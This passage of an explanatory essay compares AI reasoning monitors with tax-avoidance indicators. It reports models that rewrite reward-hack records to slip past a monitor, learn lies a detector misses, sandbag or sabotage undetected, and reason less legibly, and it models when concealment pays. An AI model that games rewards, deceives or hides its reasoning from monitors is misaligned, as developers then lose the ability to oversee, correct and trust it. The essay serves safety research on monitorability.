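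Anthropic's 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model rewrote records of reward hacks to make them harder for one of the company's own monitors to detect. A single rewrite reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough for Anthropic to class it as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks were caught less often than that. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor.

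### Limits on how far training may move the model

Developers can also restrict how far a model moves from its starting point. In GRPO, training maximises R − βD, where R is the reward and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β penalises this movement more heavily.

When the detector had a recall of about 70%, lying fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised β. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. Changing β made much less difference when recall was about 91%.

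The model that maximises R − βD gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(R/β). This exponential dependence may explain why a small change in β can matter so much. Suppose true answers earn a reward of 1, a certain kind of lie always escapes the detector and earns 2, and the starting model tells this lie once in a million answers. Training multiplies the odds of the lie by e^(1/β).

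| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a nearly honest model into one that nearly always lies. The numbers are invented, and real training may stop before it reaches the optimum. The calculation also shows that a lie is harder to learn if the starting model almost never tells it.

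With β set to 0.001, one of Cundy and Gleave's models answered every question from a single template, a statement that it was responding with caution followed by a vague reference to "initial reports". The detector missed these answers, but anyone who read a few of them would have noticed something wrong. At the default β of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent.

A limit of this kind preserves whatever the starting model does. Cundy and Gleave started from a model that its developers had already trained to be honest, and they warn that a different starting model could give different results. They also doubt that such a strong limit is practical for the largest reasoning models, because developers now use ever smaller values of β.

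Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway. When a model was trained with a KL penalty, which discourages departures from the starting model's behaviour, its reasoning didn't match what it did, whereas a model trained without the penalty also hacked but reasoned faithfully. Perhaps the penalty discouraged the first model from writing about a hack because the starting model rarely wrote such things, while the reward for hacking was large enough to outweigh the penalty. Two runs can't settle this, but a KL penalty that keeps a model's answers honest may not keep its reasoning informative, because the starting model may already produce innocent-looking reasoning.

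### Lies just below the threshold

The model that lied in 93% of its answers had trained against a detector with 57% recall. Nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above the usual range for true answers. The model had changed only enough to pass, like a company that reduces its passive income to exactly 75%. Developers could have caught many of these lies by lowering the threshold, but that would also have caused more false alarms.

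They would have had less success with the DPO model. Its answers also had raised scores, but 85% of them were true, so a lower threshold would have flagged many honest answers.

The experiment's detector always used the original model's activations, so a model in training could evade it only by changing its wording. Using the activations of the model in training would be a harder test, because that model might also learn to represent lies differently internally. The low rates of lying are also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Some of the 8% rate of lying may therefore be due to the judge's mistakes.

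Cundy and Gleave advise developers to use detectors with recall above 90%, to prefer methods like DPO that don't explore, and to keep the model close to an honest starting point. They also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. Their results show that training against a detector doesn't always produce concealment, but the conditions for producing honesty are strict, and a developer under commercial pressure has reasons to relax most of them.

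### Accidental grading at Anthropic

A company can also put pressure on its models' reasoning unintentionally. Anthropic disclosed in its risk update that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

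The 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error put pressure on the reasoning, because some reward code only checks whether a result is correct and would give the same score whatever the reasoning contained. But in some cases the code included preference models, which score how good a response is, and an incriminating sentence could well have changed their scores. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

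Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier errors of this kind. Anthropic had exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to its graders, apparently because the company had not decided whether to avoid this. A separate error with Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

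Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. An automatic test would work better there. A program could alter only the reasoning in many samples and check whether the reward changes.

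Redwood estimates that in a couple of weeks one person could have built a fairly reliable process for catching such errors. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case does not depend much on readable reasoning, which may explain why preventing these errors was not a top priority.

### Reasoning that a model needs

Redwood distinguishes between a model's tendency to write its thoughts down and its need to do so to complete a task, and thinks training against the chain of thought mostly changes the tendency. On this view, a monitor first loses evidence of simple misconduct, such as the test edits in Baker and colleagues' experiment, and keeps more of its evidence of complicated sabotage.

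Anthropic makes a similar argument about Mythos Preview. If a topic never appears in the model's written reasoning, the model can process it only within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token (a word or part of a word). That rules out long chains of reasoning about the topic. Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it. Its results did not get worse when the researchers paraphrased that reasoning, so the original wording did not contain useful hidden information.

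The argument is weaker for tasks that need little reasoning. Anthropic gives subtle sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a possible example. It also has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons.

SHADE-Arena gives some indication of how well models can conceal what they are doing by testing whether they can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. That rate is still low, but it may understate the model's ability because the instructions for the secret task appear in the prompt, which makes it harder for the model to avoid mentioning them. Nobody knows how much of the increase, if any, came from the accidental grading.

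Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that the accidents are not the main reason. Anthropic's models don't strongly separate their reasoning from their answers and sometimes reason in the answer itself, so training that improves the answers may also change the reasoning.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

The same Redwood post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping optimization pressure off its models' reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect such errors automatically. When it scanned past training runs, it found that some graders (language models that score an agent's work for the reward) had seen the reasoning of models up to GPT-5.4.

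OpenAI concluded that accidentally letting graders see models' reasoning during training probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the error had not affected this measure, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

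Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare behaviour that an average could hide.

The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete attempts at a task). Redwood imagines that the model's reasoning mentions a misaligned aim, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of those, and that the grader lowers the score only in those cases. The penalty would then apply to 0.0015% of all trajectories, or 15 in every million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times larger, which appears to be a slip.) Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the aim without teaching it to give up the aim.

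The monitorability measure might not detect this. If the model's reasoning stays the same in the other 99.9% of cases, a test of ordinary misconduct will give the same result as before. The comparison between graders is also too coarse. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, so a 1% change caused by seeing the reasoning would not stand out.

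Fifteen in a million may still be a lot of training, because Redwood guesses that the run could have involved ten trillion tokens. The affected share would then be 150 million tokens, or 15,000 trajectories of 10,000 tokens each. That could be enough for a model to learn a narrow habit, although nobody has shown how much training such a habit requires. Redwood argued that the affected amount was plausibly larger than in almost all the research on how quickly training damages monitorability. That comparison is less certain once the multiplication is corrected, and it also assumes that a weak effect on many trajectories adds up to a strong effect on a few.

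OpenAI ran its own experiments on this question. All but one put pressure on more samples than the error had affected in any released model, and this much training did not change the features of reasoning that the researchers examined, including how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds this compelling for those features. However, a rare mention of a bad aim might respond differently, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test that directly.

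Redwood puts the chance that the error suppressed concerning statements at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, a monitor might catch the model trying to do damage, because the planning would show in its reasoning. The greater loss would be evidence about what the model wants, which developers need to decide how far to trust it. Later models that learn from its outputs could also learn to withhold such statements.

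How reassuring this is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company knows the size of the training run but treats it as commercially sensitive. Its staff told Redwood that the imagined case was unlikely but could not explain why. Redwood says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable results.

### GPT-6 Astra reveals less

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, gave clearer grounds for concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Months earlier, OpenAI had described models' limited control over their reasoning as a good thing in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought,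 and that’s good*.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage of the system card which says that OpenAI tested Astra both with and without an incentive to evade monitoring. The Stack quotes another passage, which reports that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes do the same with certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers from this that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the view that a model can most easily leave out thoughts it doesn't need to write down.

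OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct. If those flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, lower recall could explain some of the difference. OpenAI also bases its judgement on other tests, including how well the model stays within its authorised scope.

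A similar difficulty affects measurements of what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now emphasises that the company measures only the metagaming a model puts into words. A model that writes down less of its thinking would therefore appear to metagame less.

OpenAI's overview does not explain the decrease. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the company was investigating the reasons and trying to reverse the trend. Astra's design may be one reason. It reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation before it writes each token. The experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that other companies would copy the design and take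 it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra harder to monitor.

### Restoring readable reasoning

A chain of thought can become harder to monitor even when graders never see it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that training which rewards only correct results may no longer give models a reason to write legibly, especially as companies do more of this training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, a reward that fails to capture what the developers want.

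If developers can't remove all these pressures, they could try to counteract them with further training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a training stage that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output. Mutual information measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, and it is zero if the reasoning gives no clue to what the model will do.

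The researchers tested this training on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models with undamaged reasoning. These results are encouraging because the training rewards a connection between reasoning and behaviour instead of the absence of suspicious words. An agent that edited a test while describing honest work would score poorly if the description gave no clue to the edit. But it could score well by using a harmless-sounding phrase whenever it made such an edit, since mutual information doesn't depend on whether a human reader understands the connection. Separate monitors are therefore still needed to check the result.

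*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) checks whether models have adapted to the particular monitor used in training. It rewards them partly on the verdict of a reasoning monitor that stays fixed throughout training, then evaluates them with three other monitors on separate data. If an improvement appeared only with the training monitor, the model would probably have adapted to that monitor.

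## When a fixed indicator keeps its value under pressure

A monitor kept out of training can reveal that an agent has adapted, but only afterwards. Judges and developers would also like to know in advance which indicators people and agents will get around. That depends largely on how hard the telltale feature is to remove.

### Comply, carry on or hide

Suppose a taxpayer or agent gains B from forbidden conduct. A visible feature of the conduct brings a penalty F, and removing that feature while keeping the conduct reduces the gain by c. Complying then yields 0, carrying on openly yields B − F, and hiding the feature yields B − c. Hiding is the best choice when c is less than both B and F. The table gives three cases with B = 10.

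| Penalty F | Cost of hiding c | Comply | Carry on openly | Hide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −5 | 8 | Hide |
| 15 | 12 | 0 | −5 | −2 | Comply |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Carry on openly |

When the penalty F is 6 and c is 8, the indicator deters nobody, but the authority can still see the misconduct. Seeing so many flags, it may decide to raise the penalty. If it raises F to 9, carrying on openly is worth 1 and hiding is worth 2, so the flags disappear and the misconduct continues, as it would even with a penalty of 1,000.

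The cost of hiding, c, also varies between people. Suppose it is spread evenly between 0 and 20 across a large group. At F = 6 everyone misbehaves and 30% hide it, so the indicator's recall is 70%. At F = 15 half the group misbehaves and hides it, while the other half complies, so misconduct has halved and recall has fallen to zero. Baker and colleagues saw roughly this result when they put the monitor's verdict into the reward.

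A larger penalty does help if there is another way to find hidden conduct. If an audit uncovers it with probability p, hiding costs c + pF on average. With c = 2, F = 15 and p = 40%, that is 8, and the actor still hides. Raising F to 25 brings the cost to 12, and the actor complies.

### Sharing the cost of concealment

A method of hiding something often has to be worked out only once, so its users can share the design cost. If n users share a design cost K and each also pays v, the cost per user is c = K/n + v. With K = 20 and v = 1, hiding costs 21 for one user and 3 each for ten. If B = 10 and F = 15, someone acting alone would comply, but three people sharing the design cost would hide, at a cost of about 7.7 each.

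Marketed tax schemes work this way. The firm that sold Ramsay its scheme had already designed it and only had to fill in the figures. K covers the legal research, and v covers each customer's own companies, trades and bank charges. A ruling against one version makes promoters design another, which raises K, but if K doubles to 40, ten customers still pay only 5 each. Raising v to 9 instead stops the scheme, because each customer would then pay 11. A rule that imposes a real cost on every user, like the two weeks of market risk that Congress required of dividend traders in 1997, should therefore work better against mass-marketed schemes than a ruling that only forces a redesign. Promoters can't increase n without limit, though, because inspectors are more likely to notice a scheme with many customers.

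In training, n is the number of episodes in which an agent can reuse a habit, K is the searching needed before a concealed version of a hack turns up, and v is the reward the agent loses each time it uses that version. The searching consists of failed attempts, so no agent has to decide to do it. Suppose a concealed version appears by chance once in 10,000 attempts. Someone with ten tries would almost certainly not find it, but a run of a million attempts would produce it about 100 times, even if the reward did nothing to make it more common.

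That leaves v as the main obstacle, and v is close to zero for a hack as simple as editing a test. Developers might try to keep n small by varying the tasks and monitors, so that a trick learned on one fails on the next. This would not stop agents from learning a general habit, such as never mentioning tests.

### Frictions outside the tax law

Tax scholars call some of these costs frictions. Schizer (2001), in *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning*, uses the word for constraints from outside the tax law, such as transaction costs and financial accounting. The article compares two American rules about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. Section 1259 applies when investors use derivatives to lock in a gain on shares without selling them. Section 1260 applies when they hold a derivative that tracks a hedge fund instead of investing in the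 fund. Hedge funds trade often, so their investors mostly have short-term gains, which are taxed at a higher rate. Before section 1260, holding the derivative for at least a year could turn these into long-term gains.

Congress used the same statutory language in both rules, and in theory an investor could avoid either one by accepting a slightly different return. Investors commonly did this under section 1259 but rarely under section 1260, because securities dealers could not supply the derivative needed to avoid section 1260. A dealer usually protects itself by trading the underlying asset, which is presumably much harder when the asset is a stake in a hedge fund. In the model, c was low under section 1259 and prohibitive under section 1260. One pair of rules is a small sample, but the comparison is unusually clean because the indicator was practically the same in both.

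When a friction blocks one route to a tax saving, people may find another. Schizer (2002) reports that investors blocked by section 1260 turned to strategies involving insurance and offshore corporations. In *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging*, Gentry and Schizer studied 61 public offerings of exchangeable securities, worth $24 billion, between 1993 and 2001. They found non-tax costs that discouraged shareholders from hedging this way, and use these costs to explain why many preferred private contracts with dealers.

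The friction that protected section 1260 did not last either. In *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps*, Brennan and Schizer (2024) describe how taxpayers later used "basket options" to get around the rule, which led to litigation over billions of dollars. *When the IRS Prefers Not to* puts the lost tax at more than six billion dollars and blames the government for failing to update the rule.

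Brennan and Schizer also criticise a more sophisticated indicator called delta, which measures how much a derivative's value changes when the price of the underlying asset moves by a dollar. A delta close to one suggests that the holder might as well own the asset. But a taxpayer can distort delta by adding a contingency, such as a term that ends the contract if the price reaches a certain level. Scottish Provident's strike price of 90 served a similar purpose.

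Brennan and Schizer would instead put a value on the difference between the derivative and the asset. If the gains and losses the taxpayer has given up are worth very little, the two investments are practically the same. An unlikely contingency has little value, so adding one barely changes the result. To pass this test, the taxpayer has to give up something valuable, which makes the investment really different from the asset. The test takes more work to apply than delta, so Brennan and Schizer would first use simple filters to exempt transactions that clearly raise no concern.

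### Moving the threshold

If an authority knows how much money or effort hiding takes, it can allow for hiding in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could choose pupils by the number of books their parents own, but parents could then buy books that nobody reads.

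In their model, a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" decides whether to change the features the rule uses, which has a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant will accept any cost below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The Jury should therefore raise its threshold by 2, measured in the Contestant's costs.

Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, each book costs 0.04, and a family will buy up to 49 books to get its child in. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, it admits children from homes that started with as few as 51 books. If it publishes a threshold of 150 instead, a family with 110 books buys 40 more for 1.6, while a family with 90 would have to spend 2.4 on 60 more and doesn't buy them. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, although many of their parents have wasted money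 on books.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the right threshold from examples when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has its own cost, however the applicant reached it. On spam-review data from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were rough.

In the Unshell example, the invented company with €20 million of interest stood to save €3 million in tax and could dilute its passive income at a cost of 1% of turnover. To make dilution unprofitable, the Commission would have had to lower the threshold from 75% to about 6%, so that the company needed €300 million of other revenue. That would catch many ordinary businesses with some money in the bank. Lowering a threshold like this is practical only when hiding is expensive compared with the gain.

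The best rule is also much harder to calculate when costs are less regular. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, so probably no method can always do it quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. These results concern the worst cases, and an authority may still find a decent rule. But they give reason to doubt that a long series of small amendments will reliably reach one.

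### When some people can hide more cheaply

Moving the threshold to 150 works only if books cost everyone the same. If they cost poor families more, the number of books partly measures wealth. Suppose each book costs a rich family 0.02 and a poor family 0.08. A rich family with 60 books can buy the 90 it lacks for 1.8, and its child gets in, while a poor family with 110 would have to pay 3.2 for the 40 it lacks, and its child doesn't.

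Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to a figure like this. They write the figure as x = η + mβγ, where η is the person's natural action, γ is their gaming ability, β is the weight on the figure and m is how easy the figure is to manipulate. Because γ varies from person to person, the decision-maker can't subtract the manipulation the way the lender in Hennessy and Goodhart's model could.

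In the special case where η and mγ are independent and have the same variance, the average squared error, as a fraction of the error from ignoring the figure, is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term comes from giving the figure too little weight and the second from manipulation.

| Weight β | How the decision-maker chooses it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the figure | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Minimises the error | 0.29 |
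| 0.68 | Keeps re-estimating after people adapt | 0.32 |
| 1 | Trusts the figure as if nobody would adapt | 1.00 |

Trusting the figure completely is as bad as ignoring it. A decision-maker who re-estimates the weight each time people adapt eventually settles at 0.68. A slightly lower weight, 0.59, is better because it gives people less reason to manipulate the figure. Keeping to 0.59 takes some discipline, since once people have responded to it, the new data seem to justify about 0.74.

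A legislature can commit itself to underusing evidence in this way. A judge would find this difficult, because each party is entitled to a decision on the evidence in its own case. Developers could give a monitor's flag only a small weight in the reward, but the model assumes that manipulation grows in proportion to the weight. An agent that stops mentioning a hack altogether doesn't fit that assumption.

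Unequal costs can also make an indicator more reliable. Frankel and Kartik note that manipulation need not lose information if the people who deserve a better result can also raise the figure more cheaply. A trading company already has an office but a shell company has to rent one, so the indicator separates the two if renting costs the shell more than it gains. In the earlier example, an office and staff cost €300,000 and saved €3 million in tax, so this condition was far from met.

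### Gaming and improvement

Renting an office may also change the company itself. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) use causal reasoning to distinguish such real changes from apparent ones. People improve if their response to a decision rule changes the quality the rule is meant to predict, and they game the rule if their response changes only the prediction. This distinction is close to the one between compliance and adaptation.

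One example is a software company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, which anyone may help write. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company gets better programmers. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute, the company gets applicants with more contributions and the same skills as before. Data on past applicants could look the same in both cases.

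Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which, because anyone who can do the first could use the same ability to do the second. A developer can try to find causes by experiment, training two copies of an agent, one with a penalty and one without, and checking their conduct with hidden tests. A tax authority can rarely run a comparable experiment, because it would have to assign companies to different laws at random.

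Avoiding indicators that are only symptoms isn't enough. In another of their examples, X raises Y, Y raises Z, and the rule uses only Z. Take X as study, Y as skill and Z as a test score. If studying makes it easier to raise the score, a rule that rewards the score can make people study. With the interaction between the two costs set at −0.5, average skill rises by 0.5. With the interaction at +0.5, people study less and skill falls by 0.5. The same indicator can therefore raise or lower skill, depending on whether studying makes the score easier or harder to raise.

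Something like this may explain why Baker and colleagues' penalty partly worked. Clean reasoning doesn't cause honest conduct, so an agent could delete the incriminating sentences and keep the hack. But on tasks the agent could solve, doing the work may have been the easiest way to produce clean reasoning.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

Developers might hope to avoid these difficulties by finding an imperfect measure that is still safe to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) investigate when such a measure exists. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. The two rewards are hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

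Their simplest example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. At worst, it scores one room above another that the owner values equally.

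The safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only 60% of the time, scores 0.6 both on the proxy and for the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. The unreliable attic cleaner therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the kitchen cleaner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general, for any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities. If a proxy is unhackable on such a set, and neither reward is constant, the proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's score is the sum of the rewards for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes it, so both scores change at a steady rate as these frequencies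 change. Unless both scores rise in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, because they also contain an open set.

A reward for avoiding a monitor's flags is also a proxy, so the theorem applies to it. But the theorem covers every policy in the set, including those that training would never reach. The robot, for example, might never try the kitchen. Under the researchers' definition, a dishwashing reward is hackable because it undervalues solving climate change, though they note that an agent is unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy could mislead the agent, but they stress that this is far from a guarantee that the agent will hack it.

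The theorem also excludes finite lists of policies, for which nearly the opposite is provable. For any finite list, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But developers may not find it, and it may not reward the behaviour they care about most.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the result on finite lists the condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line when each is described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Along such a line, every reward either stays constant or rises steadily in one direction. Any two rewards that aren't constant then agree on every comparison between policies or disagree on every one, so no useful compromise exists. The paper describes the original's omission of this condition as a minor oversight.

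The paper mainly studies world models, which are an agent's predictions of how its surroundings respond to its actions. World models can also rank two policies in the wrong order, and the paper proves that such errors are practically unavoidable on large sets of policies. A finite set of policies guarantees a safe alternative for rewards but not for world models. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a relaxed version of the problem.

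Other researchers use a weaker standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. It counts optimising the proxy as hacking only if this produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward meets this standard.

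The weaker guarantee is easier to achieve, but it can permit a lot of cheating. Suppose a base agent solves 30 tasks out of 100 and never cheats, while a trained agent solves 50 and cheats on the other 50. If the true reward counts a cheated task as 0, the trained agent scores 50 and the base agent scores 30, so the trained agent isn't hacking by this definition. If a cheated task counts as −1, the trained agent is hacking, because its score falls to 0, below the base agent's 30.

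### Conditions for survival

The cost model suggests four conditions under which hiding stops being worthwhile. One is that the feature is part of the wrong itself. The indicator can then keep its value, because removing the feature also removes the benefit B. In Hardt and colleagues' spam data, a message meant to spread malware is of little use without the link to the malware. Scottish Provident would have risked a real loss if it had stopped its two payments of £20 million from cancelling out. A program that passes its tests only while a hack works is cheating by definition, so no change of wording could have got it past Baker and colleagues' check. Such indicators are the most durable, but using them requires knowing exactly what the wrong is, as Baker and colleagues did with those two hacks.

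The drawbacks of hiding may also outweigh the gains. Dow, for example, would have had to pay its foreign partners to take a real risk. Cundy and Gleave's models mostly stopped lying when a strong limit kept them close to an honest starting point. By contrast, Treasury bills cost a company with spare cash almost nothing, so they are an easy way around a simple profit test. An indicator protected by the expense of hiding can lose that protection even if the rule stays the same. If better software cuts the design cost K from 20 to 5, a single user's total cost of hiding falls from 21 to 6.

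A set of indicators can work if it covers every alternative and nobody can add a new one. STEALTH's complete score sheet met this condition because the program could not invent a new kind of transaction. Section 1260 did not meet it, since investors could turn to insurance and offshore companies. OpenAI's engineers sharply reduced cheating by fixing the bugs behind two common hacks, but their agent had also found rarer hacks. The condition is more likely to hold in a small programming environment, where engineers control every file, than in an economy where people can write new contracts.

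Finally, an indicator keeps its value if it doesn't affect the reward, because F is then zero and hiding gains nothing. The OpenAI monitor that caught 95% of the runs with known hacks had no influence on the agent's reward. A penalty smaller than the cost of hiding has the same effect, as when F = 6 and c = 8. The indicator then provides information without deterring anyone, so whoever uses it needs another way to stop the conduct. This is easier for a developer, who can repair a training environment, than for a court, whose decisions attach legal consequences to the facts they rely on. Evelyn Gregory had little reason in 1928 to keep Averill Corporation in existence for more than six days, but taxpayers who read the Supreme Court's 1935 opinion had a reason to keep similar corporations going longer.
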